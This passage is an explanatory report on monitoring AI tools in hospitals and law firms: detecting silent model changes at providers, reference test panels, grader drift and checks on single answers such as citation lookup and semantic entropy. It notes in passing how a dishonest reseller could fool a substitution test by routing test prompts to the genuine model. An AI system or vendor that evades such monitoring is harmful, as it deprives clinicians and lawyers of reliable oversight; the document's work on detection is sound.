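|---|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.1 and Opinion 512 | States adopt the rule; the opinion is advisory | Understand the tool and keep up with its risks | Only indirectly |
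| Rule 11 | In force | Reasonable inquiry before signing | No |
| Northern District of Texas rule | In force | Disclose that generative AI was used | No |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Under study | Show that AI output is reliable, ordinarily through an expert | Only indirectly, through the note on reproducing and auditing output |
| Guidance in England and Wales | In use | Verify output and take responsibility for it | No |
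| Ontario's draft rules | Text due in November 2026 | Rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes | Not known before publication |

Courts could ask for the model's name, its version and the date of each output, but many lawyers couldn't comply. A firm that requests a dated snapshot of a model can record the snapshot's identifier. A lawyer who types into an ordinary chatbot usually can't, because the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined didn't disclose which snapshot was in use. Court rules bind the people in the case but, unlike the EU's AI Act, don't bind the provider, so a judge who wanted this information could at most refuse to rely on output that came without it.

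## Testing whether the model behind a service has changed

Customers who can't find out which version of a model they are using can still test the service from outside. They can detect a change within hours or days with a cheap automatic test, but they can't use it to judge whether the new answers are worse or less safe for their purpose. To find that out, a hospital or law firm needs to test the model on a set of cases with agreed answers.

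A service's replies can change without becoming less accurate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a program that regularly sends the same prompts to a service and compares the replies. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a company that runs open models for customers. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The replies had shifted measurably, but nothing suggests that they had become less accurate. Such tests can also miss a harmful change. If a vendor removes the guideline for one condition from the collection its triage tool searches, the replies to general test prompts may stay the same while the advice on that condition gets worse.

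### Log probability tracking

The cheapest test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some services return them with the text for the few likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored services with them as follows:

1. Every hour, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the service).
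2. For each token, average the values over 24 requests, and do the same for the next 24. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

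The third step gives the test statistic:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. Suppose a service returns only two tokens, and their probabilities change from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%. The log probabilities change from −0.22 and −1.61 to −0.36 and −1.20, so the differences are 0.13 and 0.41, and $S$ is 0.27, which wouldn't trigger an alarm. A value of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

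A meaningless letter works as a prompt because retraining or rounding a model usually alters all of its weights, which shifts its scores whatever the prompt. To test how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, by training them slightly further, removing weights or adding noise to the weights. They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a comparison between the original and an altered version than to one between two samples of the original. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

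Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeated algebra questions from a standard exam and 0.670 for an older method that compares whole replies. The confidence intervals for tracking and the exam overlap, so the evidence that tracking is more accurate is modest. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the exam and $146 with the comparison of replies.

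#### Changes found at ten providers

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company to other programs. For each provider, the third column gives the tracking time summed over all its endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Suspected changes |
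|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

That is almost one suspected change per endpoint per year, but the rate varied widely. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly released weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. The researchers detected one in GPT-4o on Azure but none at OpenAI's own endpoints. A hospital that buys a model through a company other than its developer therefore needs to test that company's service.

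No provider has confirmed any of these changes. Of the four that the researchers asked, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial. On a model at Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text.

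The alarm rule will also miss some real changes. The laboratory tests show that log probabilities can reveal a single step of further training, but the alarm rule used in the field is not triggered by any shift below 1.0, however consistent it is. The rule also compares each day only with the day before, so it might miss a provider gradually moving its traffic to a new model over two weeks. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline as well would help.

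The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Providers can also make the test harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own service still accepted them.

### Tests for services that return only text

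At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, so a small change to the model doesn't show in the text. The exception is a prompt after which two tokens have almost exactly the same probability. Tiny rounding differences then determine which one the model picks, so the output varies from one request to the next. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call such a prompt a border input and base the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026) on it.

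One way to detect a change is to send a service many very short prompts, three times each, keep five that produce more than one answer, and record 50 answers to each as a reference. Each later test sends these five prompts three more times. Their answers vary because two or more tokens are tied as the most likely. A small change in the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then produces the same token every time.

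Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are tied, all three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is about one in a thousand, and repeating the test on later days strengthens the evidence.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best rival method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 for $67. Border inputs were also fairly easy to find, and a search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one for 78% of them. The method failed on two of OpenAI's open models at Amazon because the service hid the reasoning the models write before answering, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

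In a separate trial, the same team tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, recording that on 29 January the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The evidence for this change is stronger than for any of the 37 earlier alarms because someone outside the study documented the cause.

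The method counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days. That is slow for a service that gives medical advice, since OpenAI released the April 2025 GPT-4o update and began to withdraw it within four days. The method would also have difficulty detecting faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's servers that degraded some of Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, only two or three of the fifteen daily test requests would have been affected, too few to change the average much.

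#### Comparing whole replies

Both methods build on the test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which applies a standard statistical question: do two samples come from the same source? The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as the original weights or, at an earlier date, the service itself. The test then lines up pairs of replies and counts the positions where they match. If replies within each group match more often than replies from different groups, the sources probably differ.

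To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of alterations such as coarser rounding of the weights. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the replies from 11 of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta released.

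It costs more than the newer tests, but customers can use their own prompts, so a clinic could compare replies about chest pain instead of replies to the letter "x". *DiFR* describes another option for a hospital that holds a copy of the model's weights. The hospital can check how highly its own copy ranked each token in the service's reply. If the two models are the same, those ranks should follow a known pattern.

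Law firms that buy access through a reseller also have to consider that it may supply a cheaper model than the one they ordered to save money. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this with five simple requests, such as to choose a number, a letter or a colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and 250 requests are enough to compare its answers with those of the genuine service. A test cost less than five cents on each of the four models they priced. But a hidden system prompt or a different setting can cause an alarm even if the model is genuine, and a dishonest reseller that recognises the test could send those requests to the genuine model.

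#### Changes these tests can't reach

All of these tests use the interface that providers offer to software developers, so they can't detect changes confined to a chatbot's own app. For example, a test that monitored a dated snapshot of a model through that interface would not have detected the April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

A test prompt as short as "x" also won't trigger a safety classifier or retrieve a particular court judgment from a legal tool's collection. Changes to the classifier or the collection can alter the answers that matter most. To find these changes, testers have to send realistic questions through the same product that patients or lawyers use and check the answers.

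### Designing a reference panel

A reference panel is a fixed set of test cases, with answers agreed on by experts, that testers rerun on a schedule. The design below has 300 cases for triage and 300 for legal research. These numbers are suggestions, but each part of the design addresses a weakness that earlier studies found.

| Part of the panel | Cases | Triage | Legal research |
|---|---|---|---|
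| Errors that are hard to undo | 120 | Emergencies, ten from each of twelve conditions | Filing deadlines, including those for civil and criminal appeals |
| Ordinary requests | 60 | Complaints that people can manage at home or take to a doctor within days | Settled questions with a leading case, sometimes one that hurts the client |
| Traps | 60 | Emergencies with a normal test result or a relative's reassurance added | Points on which no authority exists, and altered quotations from real judgments |
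| Rewordings | 30 | Emergencies from the first row in vaguer or more colourful language | Deadline questions from the first row with the options reversed or a "not" added |
| Later messages | 30 | A warning sign that the patient mentions only in the third message | A date near the start of the chat that decides a later question |

Without the ordinary requests, a triage tool that sent everyone to hospital could pass the test, because it would get every emergency right. A legal tool that refused to state any deadline could also pass, because it would never state a wrong one.

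For triage, a panel of at least three clinicians should independently choose the level of urgency before discussing the case. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, distinguish disagreements caused by a mistake from defensible ones. If one clinician overlooked a stiff neck, for example, the panel should correct that answer. If two good doctors would treat the same patient differently, the panel should accept both answers.

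The test messages should look like those that patients send. The tool should answer in its usual format, because the replication of the Mount Sinai test showed that changing the format can alter the advice. Each case should start in a new chat so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Lawyers can score much of the legal panel by simple rules. A deadline is either right or wrong, and a court database shows whether a case exists and contains the quotation. If no authority exists for a point, the tool passes by reporting that it found none. Unsettled questions have no right answer, but a firm could run a few repeatedly and watch for a shift in how often the answers favour each side, as suggested earlier for the federal appeals.

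A hospital could run the whole panel weekly and whenever a change test raises an alarm. It could also run 30 of the most dangerous cases every day, because an update can be introduced and withdrawn within a week.

#### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a tool passes all 300 cases. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

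$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

A perfect score therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. In the hypothetical chatbot that 20,000 people with emergencies consult each day, that rate would affect 200 people a day. Reducing the 1% limit tenfold, to 0.1%, would take ten times as many cases, or 3,000 perfect answers.

The limit is much higher for each individual condition. Ten correct answers about asthma are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A hospital that is worried about one condition should add cases for it. Running the same ten cases thirty times wouldn't help much, because it would show how consistently the tool handles those cases, not how it handles others. For the same reason, the thirty rewordings in the panel don't count as fully separate cases. Without the rewordings, the overall limit is 1.1%.

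The calculation also assumes that the cases in the panel resemble those in actual use. A tool might pass 300 well-written cases but fail when patients leave out half their symptoms, as many did in the Oxford trial.

#### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When a panel isn't perfect before or after an update, the useful figures are how many cases became wrong and how many became right. Suppose a tool got 270 of 300 cases right before an update and 250 afterwards, with 30 cases newly wrong and 10 newly right. McNemar's test compares these two numbers and ignores the cases that didn't change:

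$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = \frac{400}{40} = 10$$

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times (p ≈ 0.002). Comparing only the totals, 270 and 250, would give p ≈ 0.016. Matching the cases strengthens the evidence because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between them.

The test is also fairly robust to chance variation in a model's answers. If nothing has changed, a case that the tool gets right 80% of the time is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it adds noise but doesn't favour either direction.

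Chance variation can look like a decline if the hospital chose its test cases because the tool had answered them correctly. Suppose it keeps only cases that the tool got right once, 300 in all, and 5% of answers vary by chance. The next run will have about 15 newly wrong answers and no newly right ones, so the test will indicate a serious decline even though the tool hasn't changed. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the cases first and then running them again to get a baseline.

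McNemar's test can also miss changes that cancel out. If 20 cases became wrong and 20 became right, the test statistic would be zero even though 40 answers had changed. The test also counts all errors equally, so thirty corrected answers about colds would outweigh ten newly missed strokes. Someone therefore still has to read the newly wrong cases.

### Watching real cases with a cumulative-sum chart

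A panel contains only the cases its designers thought of. A hospital can also have clinicians review a random sample of the tool's real answers, and use a cumulative-sum chart to decide when failures have become too frequent. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that statisticians developed such charts to monitor surgeons' results, and propose a version for clinical AI.

Suppose reviewers normally find that 2% of the answers are unsafe, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 6%. The chart starts at zero. Each unsafe answer adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, because unsafe answers are three times as likely at the higher rate. Each safe answer subtracts 0.042, the size of ln(0.94/0.98). The total can't fall below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches 4, which can happen after four unsafe answers if there are no more than nine safe ones between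 the first and the last.

If the rate has risen to 6%, each case adds an average of 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417, or about 0.0267, to the total. Dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.0267 gives a rough estimate of 150 reviewed cases before the chart signals. A fuller calculation, which allows for the floor at zero and the final step past the threshold, gives about 130. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs only about once in 4,000 cases.

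A hospital that reviews 50 answers a week would therefore need about three weeks to detect the rise. If the tool gives 1,000 answers a week, it would give about 120 additional unsafe answers in that time. Reviewing more answers each week is the only way to shorten the wait without causing more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 would save roughly 37 reviews, but false alarms would be more than twice as frequent.

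The chart can also be misleading when the mix of cases changes. For example, if an outbreak brings in more patients with unclear symptoms, the failure rate may rise even though the tool hasn't changed. Risk-adjusted charts account for this by giving less weight to a failure on a hard case than to one on an easy case, but they only work if someone can estimate the difficulty in advance.

### False alarms from testing too often

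A chart is better suited to continuous monitoring than repeated ordinary significance tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weekly results were independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a system that rechecked recent scores after every new one raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

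Li replaces the repeated test with a running score. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each result by a factor above 1 if the result suggests a change and below 1 if it doesn't. Li sets the factors so that the score isn't expected to grow if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most one in twenty, however often anyone checks. Leshin and colleagues use a related method in Stability Monitor.

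A statistically sound test can still raise alarms about changes that are real but unimportant. In November 2025, almost every round of tests by Stability Monitor found a change in a model that DeepInfra was running, while the same model was completely stable at Moonshot, the company that made it. A clinic that withdrew its tool after every such alarm would soon ignore the alarms or stop using the tool. It makes more sense to run the reference panel after an alarm and use the results to decide what to do next.

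### How a panel loses its value

A panel stops working if its cases leak into a model's training data. The hospital sends the provider the same 300 questions every week. A later model may have learned the answers if the provider trains on its customers' inputs or if somebody publishes the panel. Its score would then rise even if its advice to patients had not improved. To detect this, the hospital can write new, equally difficult cases and compare the scores. If a model gets 95% of the old cases right but only 85% of the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones.

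A panel also stops providing independent evidence if the hospital's own staff keep rewriting the system prompt until the tool passes, because they have then fitted the tool to those cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that replacing some cases from time to time doesn't by itself prevent this. They recommend basing release decisions on cases that nobody used during development, or on a fixed plan that limits how much developers learn from repeated tests.

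The agreed answers also go out of date. If a court changes a deadline from thirty days to twenty-one, a tool that correctly switches to the new deadline will appear to have become worse, while one that still gives the old deadline will pass. Each legal test case should therefore record when a lawyer last checked it, and a clinician should review the triage cases when a guideline changes. When an answer is corrected, earlier results should be rescored, or the comparison over time will mix two standards.

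Even a fixed panel with correct answers can't show how a tool performs on today's patients or legal questions, so the hospital needs both the panel and the review of fresh cases. If the panel's score stays steady while reviewers find more failures, the likely cause is a change in the cases or a fault that the panel doesn't cover.

### When the grader changes

Clinicians can't read thousands of answers a week, so many teams have another language model grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health care studies that did this. Where researchers had compared the grader with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

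A grader can miss the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which graders of eight designs could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. Such a grader would probably pass the discharge summary that omits a penicillin allergy. They also cite a study of a children's decision-support tool, in which graders that had to choose pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe.

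The grader is also a model that its provider can update, so the scores may change even when the tool under test hasn't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the effect of replacing version 3.1 of a Mistral model with version 3.2 to grade the same proposals. The new version gave the same single score to 93% of them, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. A dashboard would still have shown scores, but they would have been almost useless for judging quality. Changing the grader's instructions can have as large an effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-taking tools in which a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

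A newer model isn't always better at grading. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares how well successive models judge whether a document answers a search. Google's Gemini Flash Lite mostly improved with each version, but on one dataset Gemini Flash agreed most with the human labels at version 3.6 and less at 3.7 and 3.8.

To find out which model has changed, Li adds a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The grader rescores them at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. If its scores for these answers drift away from the human grades, the grader must have changed. If those scores hold steady while the scores for new answers fall, the tool or its cases have probably changed.

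Li tested this by switching the grader from one Gemini model to another, and the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter grading instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The tests used general chatbot answers and summaries, with no medical or legal material. The rule attributes the change to the grader whenever both alarms go off close together, so if a provider updated the tool and the grader in the same week, a real decline in the tool could go unnoticed. After a double alarm, clinicians should therefore grade some answers themselves.

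Some simple precautions reduce the problem. *ROSE* (2026), a method for grading database queries, labels every score with the grader's model and release month. Its developers replace the grader only if a new one agrees better with experts on four measures. Hospitals and law firms can also rely less on AI graders by checking some things without a model, such as whether a triage tool chose the right level of urgency or whether a cited case exists.

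## Checking single answers as they are produced

Even if a panel shows that a tool gets 99 of every 100 answers right, a doctor or lawyer still needs to know whether the answer on the screen is wrong. They can compare it with a trusted source, other answers from the same model, or the judgment of another model or a person. Some of these checks work equally well throughout a response, while others become weaker after an error.

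### Why spot checks fail

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, of which 3 are fabricated, and a lawyer checks 10 at random. The chance that all three fabricated citations are among the 30 unchecked ones is:

$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39}\times\frac{28}{38}\approx 41\%$$

| Citations checked at random | Chance of missing all three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% |
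| 30 | 1% | 41% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

Finding one fabricated citation should prompt the lawyer to check the rest, so the middle column matters most. The figures hold wherever the fabricated citations are in the brief, because the lawyer chooses which citations to check at random. A lawyer who checks only the first ten will miss all three if they come later. In Chakrabarti's tests, unsupported claims generally became more common towards the end of an answer, so the opening is a particularly bad place to look for them.

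### Looking up every citation and dose

Checking every citation is more practical if software does part of the work. A full check has four steps:

1. Find every citation in the text.
2. Look each one up in a database of judgments, and confirm that the names, court and date match.
3. Search the judgment for any quotation, word for word.
4. Read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the point.

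Software can do the first three steps. The second would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. Most of the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher* would have passed the second step, because the brief attributed them to real judgments, but failed the third. Only a reader at the fourth step would have noticed that the brief misreported an earlier court's ruling on a sanction.

The lookup works equally well anywhere in the response, and an update to the model doesn't change the judgments in the database. The first step may be the weakest, since a language model that extracts the citations could miss some. The database may also lack a real but unpublished order, so a person should check each failed search.

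Medical references allow a similar check. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions and checked the citations against PubMed, an index of medical research, and CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive answer about it had to be unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan also ranked errors by severity, because an invented reference and an invented treatment protocol may affect a clinician's actions in quite different ways. A citation lookup can catch an invented reference, but not an invented protocol that the model gives without a source.

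Software can check a drug dose by extracting the drug, amount, route and frequency and comparing them with a hospital's drug reference. One gram of paracetamol every four hours adds up to six grams a day, above the usual adult maximum of four. The software has to check frequency as well as amount because some drugs, such as methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, are taken once a week, and taking a normal weekly dose of methotrexate every day can be fatal. The check also needs the patient's age, weight and kidney function. It will still pass a normal dose of the wrong drug.

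### Asking again and comparing the meaning

Many answers, such as whether a particular patient should go to hospital, can't be looked up in a database. One way to check them is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure whether the answers agree in meaning. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

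Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "thirty days" and "the limit is 30 days" count as one answer. It then calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_{10}p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers give thirty days, $E$ is 0. If eight give thirty and two give fourteen, $E$ is 0.22. An even split between the two gives 0.30.

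Farquhar and colleagues tested this on questions about general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic, using ten answers per question. The average AUC was 0.79, meaning that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time. Three other methods scored about 0.69 or 0.70. The models they tested are now old.

Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. In one example, some answers gave a full date and another gave only the year, so the method treated the model as uncertain. Jones (2025) tested semantic entropy on questions from a British examination in obstetrics and gynaecology. The AUC was 0.76 overall and 0.97 on a part that specialists had marked. However, the grouping worked in only 30% of cases, so the 0.97 is a poor guide to how the check would perform in a clinic.

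#### Detection and false alarms in radiology

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 questions about medical images. They asked each question 15 times and rejected it if the entropy was above 0.3. Their accuracy figures imply the following rates:

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of unflagged answers that were wrong |
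|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 32% |

The paper gives an accuracy of 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but its results for the two sets of images add up to 68.3%. The table uses the higher figure, which also matches the improvement the paper reports.

The threshold is rather lenient for questions with two possible answers. If a model recommended going to hospital in nine of 15 answers and staying at home in the other six, the entropy would be 0.29, which is too low to trigger an alarm. A hospital could flag any disagreement between answers, but it would then get more false alarms.

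Agreement between answers was almost no guide to accuracy on the hardest questions, which asked what was abnormal in the image. GPT-4.1's answers were consistent enough to pass on 31 of these 125 questions, but only 3 of the 31 were right. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The radiology results suggest that it can reduce errors but would still let many through.

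#### Errors late in a response

A long answer contains many claims, so Farquhar and colleagues adapted the method for biographies. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. This allows the method to check claims throughout a long answer, but it takes a lot of computing. A brief with 40 claims and two questions per claim would need 240 new answers, and the software would then have to compare their meanings.

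The check also seems to weaken after the first error. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy for unsupported claims in the answers of four small Qwen3 models. The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker where most of the errors were. He compared unsupported claims only with each other, so the result doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

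If the draft is still in the conversation when the model answers again, every new answer may repeat the draft's mistake. Asking in a new chat should help if the question doesn't contain the mistake. "What is the time limit for this appeal?" is a better test than "When does the fourteen-day limit expire?", which will probably produce consistent answers even if the limit is thirty days.

#### Errors that the model makes every time

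Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If a legal tool gives the right deadline in all ten runs before an update and the same wrong deadline in all ten runs afterward, the entropy is zero both times. In the telephone-triage test described earlier, an agreement check would have passed all 12 notes to which GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong level in every run.

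Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same problem in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They set the entropy threshold to keep the error rate among unflagged answers at a chosen target, then tested it on new questions. On biomedical questions, one Mistral model's actual error rate stayed well above the target whenever the target was low.

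Rewording the question can reveal an answer that depends on one phrasing. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined rewording with an improved way of grouping answers. Their method did better than earlier ones on two sets of general questions. But a model that has learned the wrong deadline will probably give it however the lawyer asks. To catch the error, the lawyer has to compare the answer with the court's rules or another source outside the model.

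### Probabilities and internal states

Checking log probabilities takes less computation because the model needs to answer only once. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used a measure based on them to separate right from wrong answers to medical licensing questions, with an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. These scores are higher than most of the semantic entropy results above, but the questions were different. In a long answer, the model's uncertainty can return to normal just after an error, so an alarm based on it may miss the errors that follow.

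An organisation that runs its own model can also check answers using the model's internal vectors. Phillips and colleagues trained a small program, called a probe, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on these vectors. Adding the probe's prediction to an entropy score generally improved the results, though it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the hardest medical questions. The probe needs training on questions with marked answers, and would probably need retraining after a model update. The study's questions all had short answers, so the results don't show whether the probe would detect an error late in a report.

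#### Johnson and Huo's warning signal

Johnson and Huo propose a signal that would warn of a tipping point before it arrives. It uses the average vectors for sound and unsound content, B and D, described earlier. As the conversation grows, the software averages the model's internal vectors for the text so far, here called $V$, and calculates:

$$x=V\cdot(D-B)$$

If $x$ is positive, the theory predicts that the next content will be unsound. If $x$ is negative, the formula estimates how much sound content will come before the output tips, if it tips at all. The prediction is unreliable when $x$ is near zero.

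This is the only check here designed specifically to detect a shift in the middle of a response. SecurityWeek's *Managing the Trust-Risk Equation in AI* includes interviews with outside specialists about an earlier version of the theory. Brad Micklea, chief executive of Jozu, pointed out that most other methods can't run until the response is complete. He thought the signal might suit medical or defence organisations that host their own models and would accept the extra cost. A hospital that uses ChatGPT can't calculate the signal, because OpenAI doesn't release the vectors.

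The existing tests don't show how well the signal would work in a clinic. In the timing tests described earlier, Johnson and Huo's vectors flagged all of the six small models' unsound answers, and both disagreements with the sentence labels were false alarms. But there were at most 16 unsound answers, so the true miss rate could still be about one in six.

Medical and legal errors may also be harder to separate from correct statements than claims about a flat Earth are. "You have thirty days to appeal" and "you have fourteen days to appeal" differ by one word, so their vectors may be very close. A hospital or law firm would have to test the signal on such pairs and recalculate B and D after every change to the model's weights.

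### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model reads the finished answer and can reject it before the user sees it. Li and colleagues compared 13 health care studies in which such models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a reviewer catches dangerous answers. If 5 of 100 answers are unsafe, a reviewer that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and misses all five. Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure because it corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. The altered concepts resemble what a reviewer would face after a subtle error.

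How often a reviewer model agrees with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. One model matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Li and colleagues also warn that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. If a triage tool and the model that reviews it use the same model alias, one update could introduce an error into the advice and stop the reviewing model from detecting it. A reviewing model from another company reduces that risk, though both models may still have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

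A narrow task seems to help. In another study in the review, a model checked 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts 89% of the time. Checking each statement separately also makes a fluent opening less likely to influence the verdict on the last paragraph. Without the patient's record or the relevant guideline, the reviewer can judge only whether the answer sounds plausible.

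### Fixed rules for red-flag symptoms

A fixed rule can send a patient to a nurse whatever the model recommends. For example, the software might alert a nurse whenever a message mentions a severe headache and a stiff neck. Because the rule depends on the patient's message, neither a late shift in the answer nor an update to the model affects it. Such a rule could also have kept the suicide helpline on screen in the Mount Sinai test, where the crisis banner disappeared after the researchers added normal blood results.

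The rule works only if the patient mentions the symptom in words the rule covers. Many first messages in the Oxford trial left out important details. Wording can also cause errors, since a rule that searches for "chest pain" may miss "my chest feels tight" and be triggered by "no chest pain". Asking every patient the same few yes-or-no questions at the start would avoid much of this. The software should also apply the rule to each later message, in case the patient mentions the warning sign only at the end.

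A language model can recognise more ways of describing a symptom, but using one brings back the risk of sudden changes. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* tested several models on invented journal entries and judged their answers against the consensus of clinicians. The models combined flagged 94% of the entries that needed intervention and left 91% of the others unflagged.

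False alarms could still outnumber real ones. If 20 of 1,000 messages need intervention, a model with those rates would flag about 19 of them, along with 88 that don't need it. Fewer than one in five alarms would be genuine. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which correctly passed only 47% of the entries that needed no intervention, would raise more than 500 false alarms.

### Human review

The last check is usually done by a person, and it often takes the most time. If a lawyer takes six minutes to find and read each cited passage, 40 citations take four hours. If a hospital's tool gives 1,000 answers a week and a nurse spends three minutes on each, the review takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job.

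In the radiology test, the entropy check flagged 372 of GPT-4o's 706 answers. A radiologist who reviewed only those would still have had to read more than half of the answers, and would have missed 79 wrong ones. Easier questions should require less review, but the hospital would need to measure how many of the unflagged answers are wrong.

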